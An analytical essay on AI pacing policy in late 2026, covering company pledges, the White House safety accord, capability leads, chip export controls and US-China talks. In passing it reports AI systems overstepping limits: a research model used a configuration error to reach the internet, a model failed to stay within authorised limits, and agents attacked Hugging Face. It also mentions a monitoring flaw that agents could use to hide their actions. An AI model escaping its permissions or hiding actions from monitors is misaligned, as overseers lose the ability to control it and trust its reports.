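In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. A competitor that had stopped in response might not have known for three weeks that OpenAI had restarted, a delay longer than the pause itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes pacing harder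 to sustain.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported the news on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later, though it restricted access at first.

These launches are only weak evidence that developers refuse to hold back when a rival does. OpenAI held its model back because of a fault in that model, so Google had no particular reason to hold back Gemini. Google had presumably also finished most of the work on Gemini before it learned of OpenAI's decision.

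### Pledges to slow down

In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months such agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

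Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with much the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said some kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

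Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. This is the clearest case of one company matching another's commitment, but Altman did not commit to slowing down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his statement did not fully endorse Amodei's plan. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but offered no policy.

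Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect people from their misuse but do little to slow a race. It would also make the race harder to monitor, because rivals would see less of what each company had built.

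Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A joint agreement would be unnecessary if every company reliably did this, but each company would be judging its own models under competitive pressure, and the least careful judgement would determine the level of risk.

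Evaluators can find problems that a company has missed. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs. Such reviews also check safety practices rather than the speed of development, so a company could pass every one and still be racing.

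### How a safety practice might spread

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it. Anthropic therefore tries to get companies to compete on safety, which Amodei thinks can spread restraint without an agreement. When a recruit accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

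The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines these claims in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates cite safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which gives its competitors a reason to race as well as a reason to copy its safety practices. He believes those practices are inadequate, so he thinks the benefit of spreading them doesn't justify encouraging competitors to race. He adds that a company could set a good example while in second place.

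Commercial motives could explain much of this behaviour. Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible sale of shares, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and investors. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also help today's leading developers stay ahead. Amodei may still be sincere, and a self-interested pledge can still make AI safer. But someone who pledges restraint for profit may drop the pledge once it is no longer profitable.

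So far, the companies have not given up much by showing restraint. Nobody has yet observed how the others respond when a leading company slows down for a year. There is also no comparable industry that did not experience the attack on Hugging Face and the public alarm, so it is impossible to tell how much of the companies' restraint was a response to each other and how much to those events.

### The White House accord

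On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

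The promises became more specific on 3 December, when the signatories met officials to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by the end of the year it would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, but they will only "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

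Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies plan to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and that they stressed the importance of developing audit standards. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed standard to apply.

The accord's commitments do not limit how capable AI can become or how quickly, so Zuckerberg could sign it and still reject a slowdown. The accord does set dates by which outsiders can see whether all six companies have kept their promises. If one company misses a deadline and the others keep their commitments anyway, that would show that their restraint does not depend on full reciprocity. If the others then relax too, it would look more like conditional cooperation, or perhaps like the companies were waiting to see whether the White House would object.

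### How long a lead lasts

How much a company risks by slowing down depends on how quickly its rivals can overtake it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI into a Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company that stopped making progress would fall about half a point behind in two weeks. The pauses of 2026 were therefore a poor test of whether a company would give up its position for safety.

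The lead can change in less than a month. Artificial Analysis, which compiles a similar index on a different scale, scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra equally at 53 on 7 September. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 led both with 58. The company leading in any given week therefore has little reason to expect to still be leading when superintelligence becomes possible.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its best open model scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of the other open models it was compared with but about 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5. The score is Xiaomi's own claim, and the gap in points does not show how many months Xiaomi would need to catch up.

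The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about seven months behind the United States. If China keeps going at the same speed, American companies acting alone could delay their progress by about seven months before China drew level, whether they stopped completely or slowed down gradually. Amodei wants 12 to 24 months, so the other five to 17 would have to come from China slowing down too, or from measures that hold it back.

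That helps explain why his essay combines pacing with measures to preserve the American lead. He wants to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect American models from theft, and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The plan keeps part of his 2024 proposal for a dominant coalition of democracies. If *AI 2040* is right that an American slowdown would slow China too, the lead would last longer than this calculation suggests.

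*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues more confidently that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's position, and that even other American companies will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the seven-month estimate is right, however, that reassurance applies only to a short slowdown.

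All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra in its laboratory while the public indexes were still scoring GPT-6, and Chinese companies may be holding models back as well. A lead on tests is also not a decisive strategic advantage. Since the leaders have not slowed down for long, no one can tell from the record how quickly others would overtake them if they did.

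### Export controls

The American government restricts China's access to advanced chips to prolong its own lead. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy, with a licence, is the second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

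Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes the controls protect an important advantage. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls American technological leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers already use. He also says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, and that it is "probably many years behind".

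Trump has argued against strict controls on chip sales to China. "China makes chips too," he said on 20 November, arguing that if the United States refuses to sell chips, China will make them itself. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, have favoured selling American chips to China. On this view, controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed home market and make the United States lose its influence over them.

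The low demand for H200s fits both arguments. It may show that China is replacing American chips because of the controls, but Bessent's estimate implies that the replacements will be inferior for years. Controls could therefore widen the gap at first and narrow it later, so people who disagree about them may be disagreeing about when superintelligence will arrive. If it arrives around 2030, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 will be too late to affect who builds it first, but if it arrives in 2050, the controls may have helped China become a stronger rival.

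Smuggling makes it harder to judge whether the controls work. Huang has told the US Senate that people smuggled some Nvidia chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco. If China stays behind, the controls may be working despite the smuggling, or China may be behind for other reasons, such as having less money to spend on data centres. Nobody can compare today's China with one that had unrestricted access to American chips.

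Participants in the debate also have interests at stake. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Trump wants to sell China only "older chips", and has suggested it could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That policy would keep China a few years behind in hardware but still buying from American companies. It would probably be easier to reconcile with diplomacy than a complete ban, though less useful to someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive.

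### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance.

The US and Chinese governments took up AI again in 2026, under Trump. His meeting with Xi in Beijing in May led to a joint Board of Trade. In September, officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

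*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of their September agreement to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and to do so again by November. The accounts are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the US-China dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between the two systems (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He expected each side to share its best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned that the two sides' interests would not always coincide.

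Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to guard against its safety risks and always keep it under human control. The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but did not describe them.

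No written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. The agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons, unlike the 2024 one, but is much vaguer.

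These agreements show that the rivals can agree when neither gives up much. A government that would keep people in command of its forces anyway loses nothing by promising to do so. The promise is therefore little evidence of whether it would slow down AI development, since it might fear losing its position by doing so.

Even so, keeping people in command could become a disadvantage in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Under pressure, commanders might come to rely on whatever the machine recommended. If one side thought the other had stopped waiting for human approval, it would have a strong reason to do the same. The agreement would then need monitoring, which it does not have.

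### Neither government wants to slow down

*The Algorithmic Bridge* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to VOA, he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though in Shenzhen he said "we have to watch it". Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the two countries' competition in AI.

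The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because his plan would slow China down partly by denying it chips. By agreeing to it, China would be accepting second place. A proposal that slowed both countries without the chip restrictions would better test whether Beijing objects to restraint itself, but American companies would have to risk their lead by trusting China to slow down too.

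Some people in government and industry want to go further. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned in an essay against handing society over to AI. He found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither can set American policy, but their statements show that the government's refusal to slow down could change.

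In September Trump was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but two months later he announced that he would create some with Xi. KJZZ notes that the announcement came as technology outages were growing in the United States, and after voters from both parties had opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. Trump may have become more worried about AI, or may have wanted to announce a result from a trip that had produced few.

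Xi has other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes his hospitality in Shenzhen as an attempt to prevent further restrictions on chips. Both countries also want to protect a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. The AI talks have taken place while both leaders had strong economic reasons to get along, and there is no similar period of hostility to compare them with.

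The latest chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. China had already threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead and both sides promised more cooperation. This was a modest test of whether cooperation on AI can survive a dispute, and a collapse of the trade truce would be a harder one.

The incident channel will be tested when something goes wrong in an American or Chinese laboratory. A prompt warning could help the other country protect itself, but it might also reveal how advanced the laboratory's AI was. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. A government that had lost control of an AI system would be similarly tempted to hide the loss, and would have much less time to reverse that decision.
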